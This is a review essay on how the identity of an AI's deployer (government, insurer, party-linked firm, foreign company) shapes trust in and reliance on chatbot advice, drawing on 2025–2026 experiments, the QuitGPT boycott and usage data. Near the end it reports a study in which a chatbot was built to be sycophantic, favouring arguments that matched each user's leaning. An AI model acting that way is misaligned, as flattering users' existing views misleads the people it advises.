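Because none of the companies had a name, the experiment can't measure the effect of an existing reputation. Prissé and colleagues describe a 2023 study of real companies, in which Frank and Otterbring found that consumers who trusted a company more were also more inclined to adopt its AI services. This is closer to a reputation effect, but people may trust a company because they already like its products. The study also concerns intentions to adopt a service rather than what people do with its advice.

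### A publicly provided chatbot

Most people who use an AI assistant get it from a company. Some studies of what people would give up for a better assistant don't vary who provides it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), for example, includes an experiment in which people chose between two hypothetical AI plans or neither. The plans differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the provider trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The results can be used to estimate how much people would pay for privacy, but not how much more they would pay for one provider than another.

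Lee and Yang (2026) preregistered an experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, that would fill much of this gap. They planned to recruit about 5,000 American adults between January and April 2026 and ask each to make ten choices between assistants, with the option of choosing none. Half would see only private assistants, and the other half would also see a public one. The assistants would vary in type of provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fee. Lee and Yang don't appear to have published results yet.

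The choices of people offered a public assistant would show how much the type of provider matters when price and performance are the same. Comparing this half of the sample with the half offered only private assistants would show whether the public assistant's users would otherwise have chosen a private one or none at all. For example, if 70% of choices went to an assistant when all were private, and 75% did when a public one was available, with 20% going to the public one, the public assistant would have brought in 5 percentage points of new users and taken 15 from companies.

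Only people who had used an AI assistant or were interested in using one would make the choices. The results therefore won't show whether a public provider could attract people who currently don't want to use AI, some of whom may be avoiding it because they distrust the companies.

According to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026), the South Korean government plans to give every resident, by the end of 2026, free and unlimited access to a chatbot built on Korean models, along with an AI agent for public services. Even if millions use it, this won't show that they prefer a public provider, because many people would presumably accept a free, unlimited chatbot from almost anyone.

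### Accepting a system and following its advice

None of these experiments gave people the same advice from a public body and from a company and then measured how far they followed it. They measured choices between hypothetical systems, stated trust, support, and willingness to pay or to share data. Kennedy and colleagues studied trust in algorithmic advice, but they compared algorithms with other sources of advice rather than comparing algorithms run by different deployers. In Liu and Sinchaisri's small forecasting experiment, one of the AI advisers belonged to a city government, but each adviser came with different tasks.

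A deployer's name could affect whether people follow advice more than it affects acceptance. A company that writes visa software has no obvious interest in whether a particular applicant gets in, but an insurer would have to pay if the woman with the worn knee had surgery. If people discount advice when the adviser stands to gain from it, we could infer little from the 5-point penalty in the visa experiment about how she'd react to the insurer's chatbot.

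The deployer's identity could also affect reliance less than it affects acceptance. Acceptance depends partly on who people think should have power over others, while people decide whether to follow advice mostly by whether it will help them. They can disapprove of a company's role in public life and still use its products because they work. For example, someone might oppose giving Google any role in visa decisions and still use Google Maps.

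Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the operator matters by attributing the same forecast to either a ministry's AI or a company's. They could compare the weight of advice, meaning how far participants move their own estimates toward the forecast, and also ask which organisation should be allowed to use the system. If participants favoured the ministry on permission but gave the forecast the same weight under both labels, surveys of acceptance would be a bad way to predict reliance.

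## Do people discount an AI linked to a rival party or country?

Most experiments on party and nationality measured how much an AI changed people's minds, which is closer to measuring reliance than experiments on public bodies and companies came. ChatGPT persuaded Americans less after they read that it was biased against their party. When researchers presented one chatbot as either American or Chinese, people trusted the intentions of the "Chinese" version less, but it changed their minds about as much as the "American" one. However, the nationality experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as the partisan one.

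### Choosing which AI to ask

Users of the social media platform X can tag a chatbot under a post to ask whether the post is true. Two such chatbots are Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, from the search company of the same name. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined the English-language fact-checking requests that users made to the two bots between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. The February 2026 version of the paper covers 1,671,841 requests and the September version covers 1,555,275, but *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports the same partisan pattern from the later version.

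People made these choices in real life, on a platform that offered both bots. But people can ask a bot a question without believing its answer. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 more recent requests to Grok and had an AI model judge which were sincere. It classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok only to mock whoever wrote the post. Others may pick the bot whose verdict their followers will accept, whatever they think of it themselves.

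People also chose along political lines when the bots had no famous name. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the matching ideology. The researchers did not tell participants that either bot was liberal or conservative, but showed them examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right one. When 293 Americans chose between the two, 89% of liberals picked the left bot and 64% of conservatives picked the right one. Among moderates, 75% picked the left bot, so politics was probably not the only consideration. Some people may have thought its sources were more accurate.

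An experiment that shows everyone Grok's answers will miss whatever influence Grok loses because Democrats are less likely to ask it.

### Believing the answer

Politics can also affect how people respond to an answer they have already received. Renault and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, using fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split by party, which did not happen with Perplexity's fact-checks.

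Republicans were presumably more receptive to Grok, since they also ask it more often. It is harder to tell why the name mattered. Musk, who has been a prominent ally of President Trump, controls both Grok's developer and the platform that deploys it. Grok also has its own political reputation because, as He and colleagues note, its makers set out to make it "not woke". A Democrat might discount its answers out of dislike for Musk or because they expect a chatbot designed that way to be slanted. Comparing Grok with Perplexity can't separate these explanations, because the two differ in both respects and may also differ in accuracy.

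DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, instead changed what people believed about a single chatbot. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs over three rounds with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

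Only the message before the conversation varied. One group read nothing. Another read that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to prevent it, with no mention of its direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and academic sources, and Democrats read about conservative websites and cable news. The last group read the same warning and information about the politics of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

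With no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points. The table shows how much smaller the fall was after each message.

| Message | Loss of persuasion (points) | Share of persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be biased, no direction given | 0.03 | 2% |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.27 | 23% |
| Training data favour the other party, plus Altman's political ties | 0.34 | 28% |

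The two partisan warnings reduced persuasion. With no message, 34% of people abandoned their belief altogether, compared with 22% after the stronger partisan warning. The general caution made no detectable difference, so people weren't just reacting to the idea that AI can be biased.

Reading about Altman's politics may have had little effect beyond that of the claim about training data. The additional loss of persuasion was 0.07 points, though uncertainty in the averages makes anything from a loss of about 0.24 points to a gain of 0.10 plausible. No group read about Altman without also reading about the data, so we can't tell how much a leader's politics would matter on their own. People who had already concluded that ChatGPT was against them may have trusted it too little for the information about Altman to make much difference.

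The information about Altman was true in both versions. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden. Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized the Democratic Party. The same company can therefore look like an ally of either party, depending on which facts people hear.

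Discounting advice from a slanted source can be sensible, but people seem to have done so even when the slant should have made the advice more convincing. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control, a policy more popular on the left. The argument goes against ChatGPT's supposed bias, so the Republican has no obvious reason to discount it. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the belief ChatGPT argued against fitted the participant's party. They also worked about equally well on strong and weak partisans, and any difference between Republicans and Democrats could have been due to chance.

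The conversations suggest that people resisted actively. DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. Afterwards, they said they were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

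The experiment shows how people respond when they come to believe that a familiar AI favours the other side. This is not strictly a deployer effect, because everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT. The experiment covered only one short conversation with one model, so the effect might fade with everyday use or grow if people repeatedly heard claims of such bias.

He and colleagues found that politics played a much smaller role. In their first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then checked four with the left bot and four with the right bot. On average, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points when a bot called them true, and trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 when a bot called them false. Wrong answers also affected trust, which fell by 0.96 for true headlines that a bot called false.

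To see whether politics affected these changes, He and colleagues used a seven-point political scale to measure how far each participant was from the bot, as the participant perceived it, and from the headline. A headline was distant if it would be good news for the other side. For true headlines, they estimated:

change in trust per extra step between person and bot = 0.099 − 0.051 × (steps between person and headline)

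For a headline four steps from a participant's own politics, the formula gives 0.099 − 0.204 = −0.105, so each extra step between the participant and the bot lowered the gain in trust by about a tenth of a point. For headlines close to the participant's politics, the formula gives a slight increase, but direct comparisons showed no reliable difference there. The bot's perceived politics did not affect how much trust in false headlines fell.

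This pattern makes some sense as a correction for bias, unlike the reaction to the warnings about ChatGPT. If a right-leaning bot confirms a story that suits Republicans, a liberal may suspect the bot of bias. The same confirmation from a moderate bot is better evidence that the story is true.

However, besides their apparent politics, the bots differed in which news sites they searched and how they framed their answers, and the right bot was slightly less accurate. A liberal who was less convinced by the right bot may have been reacting to its politics, its sources or its arguments. These differences could also have hidden an effect of the bots' politics, for example if a bot's good arguments made up for distrust of its politics.

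Participants rated the bots' politics after using them, so some may have rated a bot as closer to their own views because it had persuaded them. This would exaggerate the effect of political distance, which was small even so. Trust in true headlines also rose only slightly more when He and colleagues had designed the bot to share the participant's politics, a comparison that doesn't rely on participants' ratings.

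Fact-checks can also work across party lines without AI. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) bases the finding in its title on an experiment with 110 liberals and 106 conservatives. People may be more willing to accept a verdict on whether something happened, especially one backed by evidence, than to change their opinion about economic policy. Both of He and colleagues' bots also had to cite independent fact-checking sites where possible, which may have reassured participants who disliked the other sources.

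### Preferring AI to the other party's officials

Partisanship can also make AI more attractive when the alternative is an official linked to the other party. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025, *Ad Machina*) asked about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set the base interest rate, which the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, sets. President Trump had first appointed the bank's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and President Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully describe him as either party's choice. Support for using AI was higher among people who read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell than among those who read that one from their own party had.

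Some people will already have had firm views about Powell that the description wouldn't have changed. DiGiuseppe and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect among people whose view of Powell's party did change, and found that seeing Powell as belonging to the other side increased their support for AI by over 45%. This kind of estimate is the difference in support between the groups divided by the share of people whose view changed. For example, if support rose by 4 percentage points overall and the description changed a fifth of people's views, the effect among that fifth would be 20 points. The effect one would expect in the whole population is therefore much smaller than 45%.

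The AI in this experiment had no party affiliation, and respondents presumably saw it as more neutral than Powell. But the central bank would deploy it, so officials working under Powell might choose the system and decide how to use it. Either respondents didn't think of this, or they thought an algorithm would be harder for a party to influence.

AI may lose this advantage if people come to see it as partisan. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's later experiment, most participants who had read no message had no strong opinions yet about the political bias of language models, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. Trump has often called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Donations by AI companies have drawn criticism and a boycott campaign from the left. A Democrat who distrusts a Republican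 central banker may not want an AI system from a company that funds Republicans either.

### An American or a Chinese chatbot

People may also distrust an AI because it comes from a rival country. In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) argues that authoritarian states are increasingly taking over the language and tools of fact-checking, and that national AI models could leave countries without a shared way of establishing facts. How far this happens will depend partly on whether people believe foreign AIs.

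Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested this with 403 Americans in April 2026. Participants read about either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Both companies were invented, and everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. For three rounds, it argued against each participant's opinion on either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

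Before the conversation, participants trusted the intentions of the model labeled Chinese 0.26 standard deviations less than those of the model labeled American. This measure combined what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity. Trust in the model's competence was practically the same under both labels.

Despite the lower trust, the AI's persuasiveness did not differ reliably between labels. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the AI's position, participants moved from 25 to 36 on average, or about 14% of the way to full agreement. This is similar to a weight of advice of 0.14. The warning labels on sycophantic AI had a similar result.

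Participants' messages also showed little sign of hidden resistance. Liu and colleagues had an AI model rate each message without telling it which label the participant had seen. Participants moved towards the AI's position at about the same rate under both labels and conceded points about equally often. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages insulted the AI or its origin, four aimed at the American version and six at the Chinese one.

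People high in collective narcissism changed their minds less, whether the model was labelled Chinese or American. Collective narcissism is the belief that one's own group is exceptional but that others fail to recognise this. Liu and colleagues had expected such people to resist the Chinese model in particular, but they resisted the American one just as much.

Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the model's name or country, which left 181 people in the American group and 222 in the Chinese one. If more people forgot that DiscoveryAI was American than forgot that ZhengheAI was Chinese, the exclusions may have made the two groups slightly different and affected the comparison, though it isn't clear in which direction.

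Another small experiment, reported in Chua and Han's *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* (2026), did find an effect of nationality in 139 responses to AI fact-checkers from the United States or China. The fact-checker's country affected how credible people found the news it had flagged, partly because it affected how credible they found the fact-checker. This indirect effect varied with how involved people were in the issue, but not with how much they knew about AI.

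With only 139 responses, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects (about half a standard deviation, if the groups were equal). Small experiments that do find an effect often overestimate it. Participants also judged flagged news, whereas those in the study by Liu and colleagues argued with a chatbot. A flag gives people less information than three rounds of argument, so they may rely more on their opinion of its source.

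### Why party may seem to matter more than country

The national and partisan results may differ less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences between the labels of 0.28 standard deviations or more, about 5 points on their 100-point scale. But participants moved by only about 10 points on average. If a Chinese label cut persuasion by 28%, as the stronger warning about ChatGPT did, the loss would be about 3 points, which they could easily have missed. Detecting such a loss reliably would take about 1,150 people, nearly three times as many as took part. DiGiuseppe and Robison had more than 500 people in each group.

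Liu and colleagues also calculated that their data were about 12 times as likely if nationality had no effect on persuasion as if it had some effect. This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one, because the alternative to "no effect" included large effects too.

The results may also differ because the Chinese label didn't make people think the chatbot was biased. After the conversation, participants rated the two versions about equally objective. The partisan warnings that ChatGPT might be slanted against the reader's views did make both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see it as biased against their party. Perhaps people discount an AI when they think it is working against them, and learning that it is foreign isn't enough to make them think so. This would also fit the split over Grok, since many Americans already associate Grok with one side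 of politics, even without a warning.

The results from He and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Most of their participants could tell which way the bots leaned, but this made little difference to how they responded. Participants could read the evidence and ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, which may have mattered more than the bot's politics. But people could also question ChatGPT in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, so conversation alone doesn't remove the effect of suspicion. An explicit warning just beforehand may matter more than a slant that people have to notice.

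The national label probably had less effect because the brands were invented. Participants had never heard of ZhengheAI, and the introduction praised it as being at "the forefront of technological achievement" in Chinese AI, which may have helped keep trust in its competence as high as for the American version. A real Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek might remind people of news about censorship or data collection. Liu and colleagues conclude that telling people where an AI comes from may offer weak protection against foreign influence. That may be right for an unknown company with a flattering description, but people could be more resistant to a notorious one.

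Using real brands in an experiment would make it hard to isolate the effect of nationality, because people also know other things about the products. An American who prefers ChatGPT to DeepSeek may just be used to it. Giving an invented company some features of real ones, such as a known foreign owner or a record of censoring answers, would show more clearly which features make people suspicious.

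The topics may also have mattered. A Chinese company has no obvious stake in whether an American thinks social media makes people stupid. Surveillance is closer to national rivalry, and there the evidence that the label made no difference to persuasion was weaker. The data were 3.5 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one, compared with 14 times for social media. Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" model, those who had rated its intentions more highly beforehand were persuaded less, after controlling for trust in its competence. Liu and colleagues suggest that these people saw the model as an actor with loyalties of its own, but they found this pattern only after their planned analysis had failed, so it could be a fluke.

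Even the surveillance question was about what governments in general should do, and either answer could suit China. An American who argued with a Chinese chatbot about Taiwan would have a much clearer reason to wonder whether it favored China.

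## Do people stop using AI from organisations they distrust?

Some people leave, but many support or use AI they have doubts about. In 2026, a boycott of ChatGPT coincided with a surge in the use of a rival, Claude, yet ChatGPT's worldwide use kept growing. Some users in China keep using a chatbot from an organisation they distrust but take their most sensitive questions elsewhere.

### Which organisations people trust with AI

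In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" (*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in tech companies. On a similar question about managing how AI is developed and used, 41% had confidence in tech companies and 26% in the federal government.

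People had less confidence in each big tech company to manage AI than in "tech companies" in general. Facebook ranked lowest, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it to develop AI. If the same is true of deployers, experiments that mention only a "private company" may understate how strongly people would react to a notorious one.

*Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reports a June 2021 survey of 4,006 people in eight European countries. Respondents trusted universities and research centres more than national governments and tech companies to ensure that AI is used beneficially. But they also saw laws made by national authorities as one of the most important ways to increase trust, so people may want their government to regulate AI even if they trust universities more.

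Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither asked about trust in a chatbot separately from trust in the company behind it. Reputations may also have changed a lot since then. Zhang and Dafoe used OpenAI as their example of a non-profit and told respondents that it sought to develop safe AI.

People who distrust the genetically modified food industry are more likely to oppose the technology. Zhang and Dafoe looked for a similar pattern with AI, but found that confidence in companies, US government bodies or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI.

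This result is weaker than it sounds because the analysis was exploratory and used universities and non-profits as the baseline, without reporting a separate figure for them. It may show only that confidence in companies predicts support no better than confidence in universities and non-profits does. The question was also about developing AI in general. Someone who distrusts Facebook might support AI because they expect other organisations to build it, and still refuse to use Facebook's.

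### Supporting AI more than trusting it

In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) tested whether people are more willing to use AI than to trust it. In October 2022, they showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of technology for self-driving cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. The descriptions also differed in how accurate the technology was, how much control humans had, and whether government agencies, private industry or users regulated it. Respondents rated how much they supported each use and how much they trusted it on five-point scales.

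Support was higher than trust in all five areas. The gap was largest for police surveillance and smallest for social media moderation, but it was always about a fifth of a point. The estimates imply average ratings of roughly 3.5 for support and 3.3 for trust. Both are above the midpoint of 3, so on average people both supported and trusted the technology.

The gap was about as large when humans had full control and no help from a machine. Perhaps people agree more readily that they "support" something than that they "trust" it, whether or not AI is involved.

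Kreps and colleagues found that changing the regulator made no reliable difference to support or trust, while raising the technology's accuracy from 85% to 99% increased each by almost 0.4 points. However, they did not vary who deployed the technology or ask whether people would use it themselves.

A second experiment examined beliefs that might explain people's attitudes. Four seemed to matter: that people who don't use a technology will miss out, that its benefits outweigh its risks, that it does a job efficiently, and that safeguards will improve. Transparency had no detectable effect. But the results mainly explained why people were less favourable to AI replacing human moderators than to AI in general. The four beliefs helped explain lower trust as well as lower support, so they don't explain why support exceeds trust.

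People may still have plausible reasons to keep using a chatbot from a company they distrust. A student might dislike OpenAI but worry about falling behind classmates who use ChatGPT. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from the app analytics firm Apptopia, offers a similar explanation for Americans' behaviour. It cites a Pew survey in which 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Yet more people used chatbot apps each day than a year earlier, although growth had slowed every month in 2026.

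### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

X users' choice between Grok and Perplexity partly follows party lines, but asking one bot instead of the other takes almost no effort. Giving up ChatGPT is harder for people who have built it into their work and personal lives, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

The QuitGPT campaign began in early February 2026. Its supporters objected to a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of an OpenAI model to screen résumés. The campaign grew much larger at the end of the month because of a dispute over military AI. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT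 as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Defense Department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's.

Nobody knows how many people left ChatGPT. The organisers' figure rose from 17,000 sign-ups to 700,000 pledges and then, in March, to 2.5 million people. The last figure includes people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, though probably a larger share of its American users.

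Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

But the number of Americans using the ChatGPT app each day was only 2% lower than in the previous week. These figures are compatible because few people uninstall an app on a normal day. If 0.1% of users usually do, a fourfold increase still means losing only 0.4% of users in a day. ChatGPT's daily users did fall by 13% that Saturday, but some of this was probably the usual weekend dip.

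### Did the change last?

Claude kept most of its gains for at least several months. The table shows Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily US users among the leading chatbot apps.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

Claude reached 16.6% in July, then fell to 14.4% in August, when its downloads were 57% below their March high. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites card data in which the number of Americans paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and June.

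The effect of the Pentagon deal is much harder to see in ChatGPT's figures. ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 percentage points in March, the first full month after the deal, but it had fallen by the same amount in February. It had already dropped from 57% in August 2025, mostly to the benefit of Google's Gemini, according to Apptopia. The boycott may have prolonged this decline, but ChatGPT might well have lost as much share without it.

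Many of Claude's new users also kept ChatGPT. Among Claude's US app users, the share who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. Apptopia concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users, but this doesn't quite follow, because Claude's daily users grew about twelvefold over the same period. If the overlap figures apply to daily users, the number using Claude without ChatGPT grew about tenfold. Some of those people could have left ChatGPT, whose daily US users fell by 12%.

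ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. Later in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly users in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had a record 61 billion sessions in September, or 81% of the total for six chatbots. This is far above its share in the table because Graphite counted web and app sessions, while Apptopia counted daily users of mobile apps in the United States. A lasting boycott by some Americans could easily be too small to notice in the worldwide total.

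### Other reasons to switch

People had reasons besides distrust of OpenAI to try Claude in early 2026. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes Claude's growth to new products and viral marketing as well as the clash with the Pentagon. Paid subscriptions rose fastest between late January and the end of February, which means much of the rise came before OpenAI announced its deal. Claude had also just gained a way to import a user's history from other chatbots, which made switching easier. OpenAI introduced advertising to ChatGPT's free version in 2026, which may have put some people off.

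The dispute also gave Claude a lot of free publicity, so people who had never heard of it might have downloaded it out of curiosity, without any objection to OpenAI. Price is a less likely explanation for people who switched from ChatGPT Plus to Claude Pro, since both subscriptions cost $20 a month.

A person who gives a political reason for leaving may also have had other reasons. Attack of the Fanboy describes Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore who was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and rambling answers when he learned of Brockman's donation. He called the donation the last straw, and when OpenAI asked what could have kept him as a customer, he answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." He might have stayed if ChatGPT had been better at coding, or if Brockman hadn't donated.

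A fall in use is poor evidence of distrust by itself. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July 2026, according to Apptopia. That was a much faster decline than ChatGPT's, and it apparently happened without a boycott.

People may also have reacted to only the most visible differences between the companies. Digiday's *In graphic detail* reports that, in the week of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee their safety. Digiday also cites an analysis that rated how positive public discussion of each company was, out of 100. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 over the period, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3.

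The usage figures also leave out people whose distrust kept them from ever signing up. According to Apptopia, about 43% of American mobile phone users had never used a chatbot app by May, though many of them may simply not have wanted one.

Researchers could learn more by following individual ChatGPT users and comparing those who objected to the Pentagon deal with those who didn't. Both groups had access to the same products at the same prices, so a larger fall in use among the objectors would be better evidence that the deal mattered. An experiment such as the one planned on public and private assistants can vary the provider separately from price and performance, but its participants only make hypothetical choices.

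### Choosing who gets to see a question

Chatbot users reveal information about themselves, and they may care which company or government could see it. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* is based on interviews in early 2025 with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese systems such as DeepSeek and Doubao to American ones. Their reasons were rarely technical. A teacher said that choosing Doubao felt like "supporting our own team", and an office worker said that if a Chinese company leaked her data, she would at least know how to seek legal protection.

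Some people chose a different AI depending on the subject. A graduate student usually used DeepSeek because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But she preferred ChatGPT for complaints about her university, so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. The Chinese authorities could get her into trouble over the complaints, while the American government had little reason to care about them, so she could prefer ChatGPT here without trusting OpenAI more in general.

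Others worried about what a chatbot would leave out. A lawyer said that Chinese systems gave only stock answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms. A user could therefore trust a Chinese chatbot with company data but not with a question about Chinese politics, and feel the opposite about an American one.

Data on daily users would not show this kind of distrust, because the student would count as a user of both chatbots. Weight of advice would not capture it either, since she decides what to reveal before she gets any advice. An experiment could detect it by giving people a list of questions, some of them sensitive, and recording which ones they were willing to ask the same chatbot when it was presented under different deployers' names.

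Twenty people in one wealthy city can't show how common this behaviour is in China. The preference for domestic systems may also be partly due to convenience, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China at the time. The student's choice is therefore more striking, since she went to extra trouble to use a foreign chatbot she didn't trust with most of her data.

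## Why would the deployer's name change how much people rely on the advice?

People may judge from a deployer's name how competent it is, whose interests its advice serves, whether it is on their side, or what it will do with their data. Most of the relevant experiments study whose interests the advice serves. Researchers tell people that an adviser will earn money from their choice and see whether they listen less. People often make too little allowance for this conflict of interest, and they may make almost none when the adviser is a chatbot.

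### Four explanations

The woman with the worn knee gets the same advice, to try physiotherapy, from her health service, her insurer and a political campaign.

Someone asking a chatbot about a bad knee may treat the deployer's name as evidence of competence. A health service employs doctors and treats thousands of bad knees, so she might expect it to have checked the chatbot's advice properly, while a campaign probably wouldn't know how to. If she cares only about competence, it won't matter to her whether the advice also saves the deployer money.

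Or she may look for a motive. Physiotherapy costs the insurer less than surgery, so she has some reason to doubt its chatbot. If the chatbot recommended surgery, against the insurer's interest, she would have good reason to believe it. (A public health service also saves money by postponing operations, so she might suspect that too.)

Group loyalty could make her accept the campaign's advice if she supports the party, or reject it if she can't stand the party. She might do this even if she knew that all three chatbots were equally accurate and that the party gained nothing from her decision.

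The deployer's name may also affect what people expect to happen to their data and rights. A patient may expect it to be easier to complain about a public body than about an insurer. She may also worry that her insurer will raise her premium if she describes her symptoms, so she might not ask for its advice even if she thinks it is excellent.

| What the name signals | When the deployer effect should be largest | What should remove it |
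|---|---|---|
| Competence | The task is outside the deployer's expertise | Evidence of accuracy on the user's own kind of case |
| Motive | The advice benefits the deployer | The same evidence, or ending the deployer's stake in the choice |
| Group loyalty | The user identifies strongly with a group | A deployer with no link to either side |
| Data and rights | The question is sensitive or the decision is hard to appeal | Limits on data use and a right of appeal that the user believes in |

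### How much should a suspicious listener discount?

A simple model separates some of these explanations. Suppose that

advice = truth + random error + slant

where the slant is whatever the deployer adds to serve itself. The listener starts with a guess of her own, and its variance, a measure of how uncertain it is, is 100. The random error has a variance of 50. If all the uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves, she will be most accurate on average if she gives the advice this weight:

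weight = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance + slant variance)

If she doesn't suspect a slant, the weight she gives the advice is 100/150 = 0.67. If she suspects a slant but doesn't know its size or direction, and her uncertainty about it has a variance of 150, the weight falls to 100/300 = 0.33. If her initial guess is 100 and the advice is 130, she would move to 120 in the first case and 110 in the second.

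Doubts about competence can have the same effect. If she expects no slant but thinks the deployer is careless, so that the error variance is 200, the weight is again 100/300. Researchers therefore can't tell from weight of advice alone whether a name made people doubt the deployer's honesty or its ability.

If she knows that the deployer always adds 15, she can subtract it. She should treat advice of 130 as 115, give that figure the full weight of 0.67 and end at 110. She also ended at 110 when she was unsure of the slant, so a researcher who tested only this piece of advice couldn't tell subtracting from discounting. With advice of 70, the two would differ, because someone who knows the slant corrects the advice to 55 and moves to 70, while someone who is unsure of the slant moves only to 90.

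Americans who read that ChatGPT favoured the other party became harder to persuade even when ChatGPT argued against its supposed bias, so they weren't correcting for that bias. They behaved more like people who were unsure of ChatGPT's purpose or didn't want to agree with the other side.

If the deployer's name changes reliance only because people expect some deployers' chatbots to be more accurate, credible evidence about accuracy should remove the effect. Suppose an independent test shows that the insurer's chatbot, with any slant counted, is as accurate as the health service's for patients like the woman with the worn knee. She then has no accuracy-related reason to rely on one more than the other. If she believes the test and still prefers the health service, loyalty or concerns about her data and rights are more likely explanations than doubts about the insurer's competence or motive.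 The test has to cover her kind of case, because an insurer's chatbot could be excellent on sprained ankles and slanted only on expensive operations, and an average over all patients would hide this.

People seem able to correct for a slant they are used to. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot that was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. The decisions of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot, even though the slant could easily have pushed them further apart.

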